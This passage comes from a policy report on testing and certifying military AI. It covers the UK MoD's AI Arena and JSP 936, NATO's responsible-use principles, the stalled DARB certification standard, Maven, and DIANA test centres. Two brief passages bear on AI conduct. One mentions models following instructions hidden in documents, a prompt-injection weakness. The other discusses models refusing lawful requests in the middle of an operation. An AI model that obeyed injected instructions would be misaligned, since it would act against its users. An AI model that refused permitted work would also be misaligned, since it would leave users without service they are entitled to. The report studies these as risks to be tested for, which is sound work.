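Powell and Oswald's interviewees broadly agreed that assurance does not mean ranking AI systems against one another. To approve a model, somebody has to decide that it is good enough for a particular use, and a ranking shows only which entrant did best. The best detector in the Arena would still be unsuitable if it found 72% of vehicles and the army needed 90%.

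Luck also has more influence when many models compete. Suppose 100 detectors are equally good, and each would find 80% of vehicles in the long run. The Arena tests each one on 200 vehicles. The typical random error in a score is then:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

If the detectors make their mistakes independently, the highest of 100 scores will on average exceed the true figure by about 2.5 times that error. The winner will therefore score about 87%, although it is no better than the others. If the test used 2,000 vehicles, the winning score would fall to about 82%. The army should not rely on the winning score, but it can correct for this effect by testing the winner again on new pictures.

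The ranking of models can also depend on how the Ministry combines the scores for each category. For example, one detector might find 95% of ordinary vehicles but only 50% of those with hostile camouflage, while another finds 88% and 80%. If both results count equally, the second detector scores higher, by 84 to 72.5. If ordinary vehicles count for nine-tenths of the score, the first scores higher, by 90.5 to 87.2. A team preparing for war against a capable enemy would want the second detector even if it ranked lower.

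The Ministry is inconsistent about what the Arena can do. In its announcement, it describes the Arena as a way to sort promising models before "more comprehensive testing", which is a sensible use, but it also claims that the approach "will ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques". An automated test of a detector cannot show whether a tired analyst will ignore the detector's marks, or whether the drone's radio will deliver the picture in time. The Ministry needs trials with people and equipment to find that out. According to Karner and colleagues, it has an in-house Experimentation and Trials Unit for tests in realistic environments.

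The drone competition shows that the risk from a model's errors depends on how the model is used. Some false alarms are acceptable when a detector marks vehicles for an analyst, because the analyst can reject them. In a swarm, other software may act on the same marks before anybody has looked at them. The Ministry also intends to add more layers of decision-making to the swarm later. Even if a supplier won with the same network that the army uses over Norway, the project team would need a new risk assessment and new tests.

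### The push for faster adoption

The Arena is now part of a wider effort to get AI into service quickly. In the Ministry of Defence's letter of 10 June 2026, the Defence Secretary and four other leaders warned that Britain would lose its operational advantage if it adopted AI more slowly than its adversaries. They had set up a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, known as Taskforce RAID, to work on combining intelligence, understanding radio and other electromagnetic signals, planning, and drone swarms.

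Three of the leaders' promises are directly relevant to testing. They would aim to make the most advanced models available "as soon as possible across all classifications", which includes secret networks. They would work with the US government to help Britain get access to American models. They would also work with the AI Security Institute (AISI) to explore assurance that can "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". The promises are cautiously worded ("aim", "help" and "explore"), and none has a date.

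The taskforce has moved quickly on swarms, sponsoring the Arena competition in September. Its work has continued through a change of government. John Healey, who signed the letter as Defence Secretary, is now Chancellor under Andy Burnham, and Wes Streeting has replaced him as Defence Secretary. On 2 December the government announced a £3.1 million contract with Arondite, a British defence company, as part of efforts led by the taskforce. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), the contract will let the armed forces swap AI models from many suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. The Royal Navy, the Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use Arondite's platform.

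A second company, Doubleword, won £2 million to give the government access to leading open-weight models on British computers over 18 months. Anybody can download the weights of such models, so testers can examine them directly and keep a copy that no supplier can change. But the testers may not be able to see the training data.

The progress of the work with the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Washington is harder to establish. Dstl and AISI already had a partnership, which the AI Now Institute criticised in 2025 as a turn towards military use of systems with serious security weaknesses. An AISI factsheet also describes defence science agencies working closely with the institute to monitor developments and respond to cyber threats. However, testing whether a model could help a hacker is very different from testing whether it can plan a supply convoy, and the work described in the letter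 is meant to cover both.

### Can one process cover any task?

Under JSP 936, approval covers only the ODD, which the team must define clearly for users. Defining it is fairly simple for a detector. For a language model that summarises intelligence reports, the team might limit use to English reports of up to 20 pages from certain sources, and require an analyst to read the original before anybody acts on the summary. If an officer then used the model to translate Russian radio messages, the tests on English reports would provide almost no evidence about the quality of the translations.

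The same software could run different models on many tasks, record their answers and mark them. Each task would need its own examples and marking scheme. AISI and the Ministry could also share tests for common weaknesses, such as following instructions hidden in a document instead of the user's.

The number of combinations of models and tasks grows quickly. Ten models and 20 tasks make 200 pairs. At 299 trials per pair, enough to support a claim that a model fails less than 1% of the time, the testers would need 59,800 trials. If a computer can mark the answers, the trials might take only days. If each trial is a flight and the testers can fly four a day, they would take about 41 years. "Rapidly" is therefore realistic for some office and cyber tasks but not for many tasks in the field.

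A model on an isolated secret network may lack the internet search, safety filters or updates that it had when civilian testers examined it. The directive requires teams to analyse these differences, so a good result for the public version would reduce the work of assessing the secret version, but teams would still have to assess it.

The promise is compatible with JSP 936 if "any task" means any task that somebody has first defined, but not if it means that a model can pass once and then do whatever staff ask of it. The second reading is a real risk because the same letter urges staff to experiment and promises to give as many of them as possible access to AI in test environments. They may find new uses faster than anybody can write down the conditions for them. Thomas reported that the Ministry does not centrally track one such use, the writing of policy documents. A short register of approved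 tasks for each model would at least show staff which uses the evidence covers.

### Who controls the model after the sale?

A model that passes every test can still become unavailable. Its supplier might close, raise the price, withdraw the product or object to how the armed forces use it. A foreign government might restrict exports. The risk to Britain is especially high for the most advanced models, because the Ministry's leaders are asking for the US government's help to get them.

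Hogan Lovells illustrates one such conflict with a fictional product called Raven Assist, which sorts sensor data for analysts. The supplier forbids customers to use it to select or guide lethal force, and can suspend the service if they do. At first the armed forces use it well away from live operations. Then a contractor connects it to another system, and its output becomes one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The customer argues that a human made the decision. The supplier replies that its restriction was meant to keep the product further from such decisions.

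This can happen even when both sides act in good faith. The lawyers recommend backing up important restrictions with technical controls, such as access permissions and audit logs, because a phrase like "no lethal targeting" becomes unclear once a tool is part of a larger system. They also suggest using the Arena to explore these limits early. Testers could give a model lawful military requests close to the supplier's limits and count how often it refuses. An unexpected refusal during an operation would be a failure to the user, even if the supplier had designed the model to refuse.

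Disputes over limits on military use can also affect other customers and contractors. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought such limits for its models. British forces that depended on an American model could lose access to it because of a dispute that did not involve them.

CSIS recommends contracts that require notice before a supplier withdraws or materially changes a service, name a successor in advance and provide the tools to move to another model. Suppliers would also have to disclose which other companies' models they build on and in which countries the computing takes place. These terms are needed even when the supplier is British, because it may have built its product on an American or Chinese model.

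Arondite's system could make it easier to change suppliers, but a replacement model has its own weaknesses. If the army had to replace its detector in the middle of an operation, it would have no time for 299 trials, so it would need to test a second detector in advance and repeat the tests whenever either detector changed. It would also need to know whether both companies had trained their detectors from the same foreign model, because one export ban could then stop the army from using both.

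## What have NATO's members agreed, and what became of the certification standard?

NATO's members have agreed on six principles for military AI, but not on how to prove that a system follows them. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB) began writing a certification standard in February 2023 and planned to finish it that year. NATO does not appear to have published the standard or said whether it replaced or abandoned it. Meanwhile, NATO has bought a large AI system, Palantir's Maven, and approved it for operations without publishing any assessment of it against the principles.

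### The six principles

NATO defence ministers endorsed the Principles of Responsible Use in October 2021 as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. NATO applies them to all types of AI and at every stage of a system's life. The last column of the table shows what each principle might mean for the vehicle detector.

| Principle | What NATO and its members committed to | Question for the vehicle detector |
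|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where it applies | Could its mistakes contribute to an unlawful attack on a farmer? |
| Responsibility and accountability | Use appropriate judgement and care, and keep humans clearly responsible | Who answers for a false mark that the analyst accepted? |
| Explainability and traceability | Make AI appropriately understandable, with ways to review and validate it | Can a reviewer find out which software version made a mark? |
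| Reliability | Define each use explicitly, and test safety, security and robustness for that use throughout the system's life | Has anybody tested it over snow since the last update? |
| Governability | Keep to intended functions, detect unintended effects and be able to switch the system off | Can the army turn it off if it marks ambulances? |
| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to minimise unintended bias in AI and its data | Does it mistake one country's tractors for tanks more often than another's? |

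Reliability is the most concrete of the six principles, because it requires a defined use and tests for that use. It also refers to "established NATO and/or national certification procedures", although few existed for AI in 2021. None of the principles sets a pass mark. Three depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", so two countries could both follow them and still disagree about whether the detector is ready.

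The principles are a political commitment. NATO calls them a baseline for its members and notes that some already have national principles. They leave existing legal obligations unchanged, and the published strategy contains no penalty for ignoring them. The German government's answer to a parliamentary question, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), describes the principles as guiding the actions of all NATO partners. The members of parliament who asked the question had asserted that the DARB sets binding standards for NATO countries. The government declined to confirm any of their background claims, and NATO's account of the board contradicts the claim about binding standards.

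NATO's own bodies have firmer duties. In the 2021 strategy, NATO undertook to carry out appropriate risk or impact assessments before deploying AI.

### The review board's powers

NATO created the DARB in October 2022 to build trust in military AI, guide its responsible adoption, and let members compare what they have learned. Each country nominates one person to the board, and nominees can be specialists in fields such as engineering, law and philosophy.

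The board's first job was to produce toolkits for the "NATO Enterprise", NATO's term for its own headquarters, commands and agencies. Members can choose whether to use the toolkits.

Owners of AI projects in the NATO Enterprise must periodically assess their own compliance with the principles. If a NATO headquarters used a language model to summarise intelligence reports, for example, the project owner might record who is responsible for the summaries, how often the model leaves out something important, and how staff can stop using it. Self-assessment takes little effort and makes people think about the principles. But owners want their projects to succeed, which may bias their assessments, and without a common standard one owner may accept ten good summaries as proof of reliability while another demands a thousand.

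The certification standard could have fixed this. Under the DARB's mandate, NATO's own bodies will ensure compliance with the standard "once issued". Until then, that rule has no practical effect, but the duty to complete self-assessments still applies.

NATO also told the board that its work must not create unnecessary barriers to adopting AI quickly. The instruction is sensible for a military alliance, but NATO did not explain which barriers are necessary, so a project owner in a hurry could use it to argue against almost any demanding test.

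### Following the standard through the record

The DARB first met on 7 February 2023. NATO (2023) announced that the board had started developing a "user-friendly" certification standard for AI and data projects, due by the end of that year. The standard would turn the principles, especially governability, traceability and reliability, into concrete checks. It would help companies and public institutions show that new projects complied with international law and NATO's values.

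That left lawyers, engineers, soldiers and ethicists from about 30 countries less than 11 months to agree on a standard in a field without settled good practice. No one had announced by the end of the year that the standard was finished.

In May 2024, a NATO adviser gave a public presentation on the board's work, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024). It listed "standards, assessments, toolkits and best practices" among the board's products but did not name a certification standard. Slides leave out a lot, so this omission is weak evidence by itself.

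The revised AI strategy of July 2024 is better evidence that NATO had changed course. NATO wanted a growing range of standards, assessment templates and review processes. It also wrote that it needed to better understand the available testers, safety bodies and certification services so that it could develop a "baseline recommendation" of best practices in testing and certification. Seventeen months earlier, NATO had expected to complete a certification standard within the year, but the published strategy does not mention it.

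Four months later, the British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 still described the standard as being in development. NATO's topic page *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, has a timeline running from 2019 to July 2026. It lists the start of work on the standard in February 2023, but not its completion, replacement or cancellation. NATO still calls the DARB the focal point of its efforts to govern AI responsibly, so the board seems to still exist.

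The public record therefore does not show what happened to the standard. The DARB may have finished a standard that NATO keeps internal, it may have turned the work into assessment templates, or the members may have failed to agree. The change of wording in 2024 makes the templates somewhat more likely, but NATO has not confirmed this. An internal standard would do little for the companies that NATO promised to help in 2023, since they could not read it.

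A possible successor to the certification standard appeared at the 2025 summit in The Hague. NATO intends to create "NATO standards of approval that build trust" under its Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which covers new technology in general and aims to get it into service within 24 months. NATO has not explained in its public summary whether these approvals will apply the six principles to AI or what part, if any, the DARB will play.

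### What the later strategies added

The 2024 strategy was NATO's response to generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and sound. NATO distinguished the most advanced models, which can perform many tasks, from narrow AI, which is built for one. It also recognised that civilian products may cause technical and governance problems in military use, and that developers may run short of good public training data.

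NATO kept the six principles unchanged, including the requirement for "explicit, well-defined use cases". Staff who want to use a general-purpose model therefore have to define and test each use separately, as they do under JSP 936.

The strategy's main practical idea was an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which would draw on the test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's start-up accelerator. These facilities would need to determine whether an AI application is safe and follows the principles under a variety of conditions. This is demanding because accountability can't be judged from performance tests, such as measuring how many tanks a detector finds in fog. Somebody has to examine orders, training and records of who approved what.

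In January 2026 NATO issued the Alliance Digital Strategy, which sets its direction on digital technology until 2035. The strategy commits NATO to promoting and accelerating the wide use of AI in its digital services "with consideration for" the principles. This is weaker than the 2021 promise that AI would be "in accordance with" them, and a project owner who wants to justify going faster will probably quote the new wording. But the 2021 commitment still stands, and the new strategy also lists "adhering to principles of responsible use" among NATO's priorities.

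The digital strategy contains little about AI assurance. NATO wants cybersecurity testing, ways to check compliance with its digital rules, and changes to its operational and security accreditation processes so that new technology can reach users sooner. The strategy does not mention the DARB or a certificate for AI, and it refers to certification only in connection with staff's digital skills. Its measures of progress include the operational gains from adopting AI, but not the number of systems assessed against the principles.

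NATO's own bodies "shall strive" to meet the strategy's objectives and apply its principles, while member countries are only encouraged to do so. However, the advice becomes mandatory for countries when they join the shared networks used for NATO-led operations, which gives NATO some leverage over countries that want to connect their software. The common rules for connecting are currently mainly about whether systems can exchange data securely, which doesn't show whether the AI's answers are right.

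### Maven as a test case

The Maven Smart System combines data from many military systems and lets staff use AI on that data. On 25 March 2025 the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) completed its purchase of a NATO version from Palantir, an American software company. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the system includes large language models, and its uses include targeting, planning and combining intelligence. The purchase was one of the fastest in NATO's history, taking six months from the outline of the requirement. NCIA expected Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, to start using the system within 30 days of the announcement in mid-April.

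NATO's rules called for a risk or impact assessment before deployment and periodic self-assessments afterwards. NATO does not appear to have published any of these assessments for Maven, even in summary. In its announcement, NCIA promised that commanders could use AI "safely and securely" but did not mention the principles or the DARB.

NATO may well have carried out an assessment in private, and much of it would have to stay secret. But NATO could still disclose that the assessment took place, who did it and which uses it covered.

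It has been more open about two other approvals. Maven reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 after meeting all of Allied Command Operations' requirements, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO's Security Accreditation Board also cleared Maven for the alliance's classified network. US Army Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, said this allowed people to use it "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities".

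Neither approval shows that Maven follows the principles. Suppose one of its language models condenses 50 reports about a town and leaves out the one that identifies a large building as a hospital. The system could still have protected every secret and met a requirement to produce the summary within a minute. To assess reliability, testers would have to count how often the model leaves out such facts and check whether anybody notices before planning an attack.

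The exercises might have produced such evidence. The Joint Warfare Centre, which runs NATO training, tested Maven in Steadfast Deterrence 2026, where the system automated parts of the exercise script and the opposing force's responses. But simulating an enemy well would be little evidence of how well Maven performs at targeting, and NATO has not published error rates for either task.

The task force's AI chief described a safeguard in Maven for handling restrictions on data in *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. If a country supplies an image marked "not for targeting", a tag can keep it out of the targeting workflow. This is better than relying on a busy officer to remember the restriction. The safeguard works only if somebody has tagged the image correctly,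 and the account comes from the team that runs the system.

Governability requires that NATO be able to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. Public debate has concentrated on the opposite danger, that an American supplier might switch the system off. Palantir told Europeans in October that NATO's Maven has no "kill switch" (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*). Ukraine had just reported restrictions on its use of Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service. Palantir's assurance is about who controls the system, but NATO still needs a quick way to stop one faulty function during a crisis without losing the rest of Maven.

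The reliability principle is the hardest one to reconcile with Maven. By June 2026 users had built almost 50 new applications inside the system, and David expected hundreds of people to be building more by the end of the year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). Maven already had more than 10,000 users by the summer. In March, a year after the purchase, the deputy commander of NATO's Norfolk headquarters had told Janes (2026) that "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". People normally discover the uses of a flexible new tool over time, but those uses can't be tested until someone has thought of them.

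A single assessment of Maven would therefore be too broad to be very useful. NATO would have to assess each application separately, starting with those that could contribute to an attack. It would also have to repeat tests when it changes the underlying model, because Maven can run models from different companies, including France's Mistral AI and America's Meta. The need for such testing is growing. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reported in November that NATO expects to extend Maven from Allied Command Operations to the whole NATO Enterprise.

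Some members have doubts about using Maven in their own forces. AFCEA reported that the Dutch House of Representatives had called for an alternative to Palantir within two years and that France was testing its own system, Arcadia. Germany's cyber chief ruled out buying Maven for now, according to Prothom Alo's *German military evaluating 30 AI tool for introduction from 2027*. Much of the European argument is about dependence on an American company. A certificate of responsible AI would not remove that dependence, but it would let governments discuss the product's quality separately from its supplier's nationality.

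### What an AI certificate would have to specify

The DARB planned a process standard. A process certificate shows that an organisation works soundly, for instance by having a separate team check each model on pictures its developers have never seen, whereas a product certificate shows that a particular version of a product meets set requirements. A company could follow an excellent process and still produce a detector that misses four vehicles in ten in the snow. Its process should reveal the problem, but the army would have to read the test results to learn of it.

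Germany is also moving towards certifying processes. BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German defence ministry's AI framework, took effect on 9 April. The ministry wants a basic process for automated risk monitoring, testing and validation, including retraining where necessary. This process has to be designed once, and AI projects then have to submit it for certification. This suits software that changes often, because assessors can examine how a project checks its updates instead of inspecting every update.

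Civilian work offers NATO some help but not a complete solution. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* describes a European document on how to assess AI products, services and systems. The document also analyses gaps in existing certification schemes.

Whichever type NATO chose, the certificate would need to answer some basic questions. For the detector, the answers might be:

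- What does it cover? Version 3.2 of the detector, with one type of camera and processor, and the company's procedure for updating it.
- For what use? Pointing out possible vehicles to an analyst, over snow, in daylight.
- What is the threshold? At least 90% of vehicles found in each listed condition, with enough independent trials to support the figure.
- Who checked? A test body that neither the company nor the project owner controls.
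- When does it expire? After a year, or as soon as somebody changes the camera, the use or the type of model.
- What cancels it early? A serious failure in service, which the user must report.

Thresholds would cause the most argument, since no single figure would suit every military use. NATO could instead require each project to set its threshold before testing starts, justify it by the harm an error could do, and share it with other members. That would stop a team that expected 90% and got 82% from setting its threshold at 80% afterwards.

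Expiry is difficult for a different reason, which is that AI models change so often. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Software-Defined Defence* that armed forces buy hardware to use for decades, while the AI models on it may change within hours. If 50 Maven applications each changed once a month, there would be 600 changes a year, or more than two every working day. Assessors could not keep up if every change cancelled a certificate, but a certificate that stayed valid through every change would soon describe software that nobody was using.

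Sofia and colleagues at the German research institute fortiss recommend demonstrating "incremental certification" between 2027 and 2029. This generally means reusing earlier evidence and re-examining only what a change affects. That is easier for ordinary software than for a neural network, where retraining can affect everything the network does. A workable rule might accept small updates that pass the old tests but require a new certificate for a new model or a new use.

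### Is a certificate worth having?

A certificate would help most where buyers lack their own experts. NATO has 32 members, and not all of the smaller ones can maintain a team that knows how to test a neural network. Companies would also benefit from proving the quality of their procedures once instead of answering 32 sets of questions. NATO's project owners could assess themselves against a standard instead of relying on their own opinion.

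How much a certificate helps depends on how well it separates good products from bad ones. Suppose companies offer 100 detectors, of which 60 are good enough. The assessors certify 54 of the good ones and 12 of the 40 bad ones. A buyer who picks a certified detector at random has an 82% chance of getting a good one (54 ÷ 66), compared with 60% when picking from all 100. The certificate helps even though 12 bad detectors have one and six good ones do not. If the assessors were careless and certified 36 of the bad ones, the buyer's chance would fall back to 60% (54 ÷ 90), and the money spent on certification would be wasted.

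A careless standard is a serious danger. If it required only documents, it would reward companies that are good at writing them, and officials might treat the certificate as permission to use the system without testing it in their own conditions. A standard written too early could also entrench immature methods, and a slow or expensive certification process would put off the start-ups that NATO is trying to attract. These are good reasons for the DARB to have taken longer than 11 months.

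Certification would also not replace national legal reviews, though a NATO certificate could supply evidence for them. The German government explained in *Einsatz von KI-gestützten Zielsystemen im militärischen Kontext und völkerrechtliche Implikationen* (2026) that states which have ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must each review whether new weapons and methods of warfare would be unlawful, and that no UN or EU mechanism gives a final verdict on such systems.

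A narrow certificate still seems better than none. It would cover a company's or project's process, come with test results for a stated use, and expire when the system changed substantially. NATO could try this on a handful of Maven's applications before asking industry to comply. An application that helps staff choose targets would be a good first choice, because its errors could kill people and NATO has already cleared the platform for missions.

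## What can NATO test through DIANA and its research groups?

NATO can use its accelerator, DIANA, to send start-ups to more than 200 affiliated laboratories, ranges and other test sites, some of which work on AI. But DIANA does not appear to have published a common AI test or a standard format for results, and a place in its programme does not count as approval. In 2024, NATO promised an alliance-wide landscape for testing AI. It has since started using new test ranges in Finland and Latvia, but has not said publicly whether either range tests AI models.

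### From proposal to contract

Suppose the company that makes the vehicle detector wants to sell it to several allied armies. DIANA publishes a set of challenges each June, and companies propose products that might meet them. The deadline for the 2027 programme was 3 July 2026, according to NATO DIANA. The detector would need a technology readiness level of at least 4 on a nine-point scale, which roughly means it works in a laboratory. The company would submit a short proposal on the technology and a longer one that also covers military use and commercial prospects. If both scored well, the company would present the detector to a panel by video.

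Each winner gets €100,000 before the programme starts and joins one of 16 active accelerator sites, where it meets mentors, investors and military users. According to NATO DIANA's *DIANA Accelerator Programme*, companies don't have to relocate but should expect to travel up to six times, at their own expense or out of the grant. The most promising companies can then compete for a second stage, called Mission Track, and up to €300,000 more.

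DIANA chose 150 companies from 24 countries for 2026, its largest group so far (NATO DIANA, 2025). They came from more than 3,600 proposals, and 15 of them had reached Mission Track, the second stage, by September (NATO DIANA, 2026). About one proposal in 24 won a place, and about one in 240 reached the second stage. Grants for the two stages total €19.5 million, excluding any money for testing.

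### What the test centres offer for AI

Governments, companies and universities own the test centres. The French centres are sites of the country's defence procurement agency. NATO's 2024 list, *DIANA Network*, includes the Estonian cyber range CR14, Nokia Bell Labs in Hungary and Milrem Robotics, an Estonian company that makes robotic vehicles. Other entries, such as a Canadian wind tunnel and a Belgian centre for plant biology, have little to do with AI, so the number of centres is a poor guide to how much AI NATO can test.

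NATO DIANA's *Updated DIANA footprint* (July 2023) maps the centres' specialisms by country. Of the 21 countries on the map, 17 list AI, 14 list autonomy and 8 list cyber. The map does not show how many centres had each specialism. For Belgium, for example, it lists 14 sites and seven specialisms, but not how many of the sites worked on AI. Britain's only entry was "operational testing". The network has since roughly doubled, and five more British centres joined in March 2024, according to the government notice *NATO DIANA Expansion*.

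One centre that does specialise in AI is at UPB, a technical university in Bucharest. UPB's *Test Center* offers computing power, the university's own test data, a driving simulator built from real data, and a first set of tools for explaining what a model does. The explanation tools might help the detector's company find out whether its network relies on shadows. The driving simulator would probably be less useful, because a tank looks different from the road than from a drone. The company might still have to bring its own pictures of vehicles in snow.

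Goldilock, a British start-up in DIANA, used Estonia's CR14 cyber range to test a system that isolates a network by instantly disconnecting it, according to Dataconomy's *NATO DIANA program brings startups into the future of defense* (2025). This was a cybersecurity test rather than an AI test, but a cyber range could also suit tests of software agents that defend networks, like those in Dstl's research.

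### Who pays, and who sees the results

Companies can compete for extra money to pay the test centres' fees, according to NATO DIANA's *Test Centres*. In 2024 DIANA awarded €7.4 million in first-stage grants to 74 companies but only about €1 million for testing, according to NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025). The testing money averages about €13,500 for each of the 74 companies.

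If a drone flight cost €500, €13,500 would buy 27 flights. Even if the detector's iced-lens warning worked on all 27, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that the warning fails on fewer than about 10.5% of such flights. Some companies will have received more than the average and others nothing, and companies can also spend their main grant on testing. Still, these sums are more useful for finding faults in a prototype than for showing that faults are rare.

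The testing agreements have the same emphasis. A company and DIANA agree on a list of test activities, and the company reports on them within 30 days of finishing. DIANA can demand its money back if the test centre does not confirm that the tests took place, but the product does not have to pass them. This is sensible for a start-up, which may learn more from failing a test in the snow than from passing another in the desert. But an army that hears that the detector "was tested at a NATO-affiliated centre" still does not know how well it performed.

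The army would need the report itself, preferably one it could compare with others. Suppose one centre reports that a detector found 92% of vehicles, while another reports that a rival product missed three tanks in six hours of flying. The army couldn't tell which detector is better without knowing how many tanks the second one flew over and in what weather. In a directory entry, Lithuania's innovation agency, Inovacijų agentūra, credits DIANA with a "standardized framework" for technical validation. It lists a mixture of NATO agreements, American guidance, cybersecurity frameworks and DIANA's own training curricula, but centres could follow all of these and still count missed tanks differently.

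NATO's auditors also found a problem with the financial records. Companies were supposed to prove that they had paid for their tests, but the only proof on file was the companies' own invoices to DIANA, with none from the test centres. DIANA replied that it had accepted these invoices when it had also received and accepted a test report, and agreed with the auditors' recommendation to obtain better evidence. The auditors gave DIANA's corrected accounts a clean opinion. They were checking how DIANA managed its money, so their findings do not show whether the tests were any good.

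### Why selection is not evidence of safety

DIANA's evaluators score proposals on novelty, feasibility, military relevance, commercial prospects and fit with the challenge, among other things. The published criteria do not include safety or the quality of a company's test evidence. The evaluators include technical and military experts, so winning a place is some evidence that the idea makes sense, but much weaker evidence that the product works in the conditions where an army would use it. A detector that misses four vehicles in ten in the snow could still win if the idea was new and the company presented it well. Novelty may even count against dependability, since new products have little service record.

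The same caution applies to Mission Track. DIANA looks for strong military demand there, but an army may want a product that has not been tested enough.

The distinction became more important in 2026, when DIANA started a faster type of competition for urgent needs, called Dynamic Challenges. In the first, DIANA asked for products to help NATO commanders make better decisions. NATO DIANA's *FAQ* required level 7 on the readiness scale, which generally means that a prototype has worked in an operational setting. Winners skip the accelerator, attend workshops with Allied Command Operations and demonstrate their software in a cloud environment. DIANA can then award them contracts for prototypes and "potentially full deployment without further competition".

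Skipping a second competition saves time, but NATO's principles still require testing for each defined use. A demonstration is a poor substitute for those tests because the company normally prepares for it and the audience sees only a few cases. If 20 officers watch a program summarise one exercise well, they still don't know how often its summaries would leave out something important, such as a hospital.

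DIANA could also use its competitions to find better ways of testing AI. The subjects it highlighted for 2026 were communications, autonomy, energy, biotechnology, and infrastructure and logistics. AI assurance was not among them, though a company that tests autonomous vehicles could presumably apply under autonomy. NATO DIANA's *DIANA at the NATO Summit* includes among the programme's results a contract for Lobster Robotics, a maker of underwater robots, to build a prototype for the Dutch defence ministry. That is a success for the programme, but it does not help NATO to test anybody else's AI. A challenge to develop software that detects when test pictures differ too much from those in service, for example, could help every later company with a vision system.

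### How much of the testing landscape exists?

Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) pointed out that NATO's 2024 promise of a testing landscape was firmer than its position in 2021, when it wrote only that national AI test centres "could support" its ambitions through DIANA. Most of DIANA's centres had joined before NATO made this promise, so their existence doesn't show that NATO has kept it. To keep it, NATO would have to connect the centres, for instance with shared test methods or a way to find out what each centre can test.

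The clearest addition since then is the NATO Innovation Ranges network. Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden signed a letter of intent to create it in June 2025. According to NATO, the Finnish communications range held the network's first event, a demonstration for Allied Land Command, in December 2025. The Latvian range for uncrewed systems began its first testing campaign in March 2026.

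Many drones use AI, so the Latvian range could become a good place to test it, but a drone trial does not necessarily test the AI on board. If testers only check that a drone can fly 20 kilometres, keep its radio link despite jamming and land safely, they do not learn whether its software can recognise a tank.

AI did feature in another experiment in Latvia, NATO's annual Digital Backbone Experimentation. It finished in November 2025 at a military 5G test site at Camp Ādaži, according to Shephard Media's *NATO experiments with solutions to integrate networks, AI and uncrewed systems*. Participants worked on connecting communication networks, AI and uncrewed systems, partly to refine requirements for future programmes. This work is useful because a detector only helps if its marks reach the analyst, but a good connection does not make those marks correct.

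NATO's plans for defence against drones may force it to be more specific about testing. At the Ankara summit in July 2026, the allies announced Drone Edge, an initiative to invest more than $40 billion in counter-drone equipment over five years. It will include a marketplace meant to ensure that systems are "NATO-tested", so somebody will have to decide what a product must do to qualify. For a system that uses AI to tell drones from birds, the tests should at least measure how many drones it misses and how many birds it mistakes for drones. If NATO published the method, even without the scores, other AI projects could copy it. NATO also launched a pilot catalogue of new products that month, but a listing there is meant to help buyers find a product and is not a test result.

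The network is also expanding. In June 2026 DIANA's board approved a budget for the following year that includes five new test centres in Romania (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania strengthens position in NATO’s innovation network*), although its interim head had said in 2025 that no more sites were planned, according to DSEI Gateway. On 29 October DIANA signed an agreement with Ukraine that opens the way for them to develop and test technology together (NATO, 2026). Ukrainian experience could expose weaknesses that no peacetime range would reveal, because a real enemy keeps changing its jamming and camouflage. Controlled tests would still be needed, since soldiers at the front rarely know how many tanks their software has missed.

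### A job for NATO's scientists

NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) is separate from DIANA and has a community of more than 6,000 scientists. It does research rather than help start-ups, so it is better suited than DIANA to studying the test methods themselves.

In one useful study, NATO would send the same detector to three test centres. Suppose each centre tried it on 200 vehicles in snow, and it found 90% of them at the first, 84% at the second and 71% at the third. Chance alone would typically move each score by only two or three percentage points, so the gap between the first and last would almost certainly come from differences between the tests. Perhaps one centre parked its vehicles in the open and another put them under trees. The scientists could then work out what a centre has to control or record for its score to be useful elsewhere. Adding more test centres would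 not solve this problem, and might make it worse if each one developed its own method.

### Is DIANA too slow?

Most criticism of DIANA concerns whether armies will buy what it supports. Carnegie Endowment (2023) warned early on that NATO-level innovation would succeed only if member countries took it up. DIANA's general counsel, Thomas McSorley, similarly told a conference in Eindhoven that nobody doubted the technology, the funding or the need, and that the real challenge was "connecting demand and supply", according to IO+'s *DIANA wants to turn European innovations into military capability*.

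Changes in DIANA's leadership cannot have helped. The first managing director, Deeph Chana, left quietly in June 2025, when the programme had an annual budget of €50 million (Sraders, 2025, *NATO tech accelerator hires new interim managing director amid shakeup*). His interim successor, James Appathurai, promised "more defence, more NATO and more rapid adoption". By September 2026, Jyoti Hirani-Driver was acting managing director.

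In DIANA's defence, it launched its first challenges only in June 2023 and reached full operating capability two years later. Appathurai credited its staff with "flying the plane and building it at the same time". DIANA has also responded to complaints about adoption. Its Dynamic Challenges let it react to urgent needs at any time of year, and its new Rapid Adoption Service can award follow-on contracts to companies from both types of competition.

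These reforms should get products to soldiers sooner, which makes better test evidence more urgent. DIANA already requires a report on every test it funds. It could ask for one extra page listing the version tested, the conditions, the number of trials, every failure, and who chose the test cases. Companies might object to showing their failures to customers, so DIANA could let them decide whether to share the page. A buyer could ask for it and treat a refusal as a reason to run its own tests before signing.

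## Would one ally accept another's test results?

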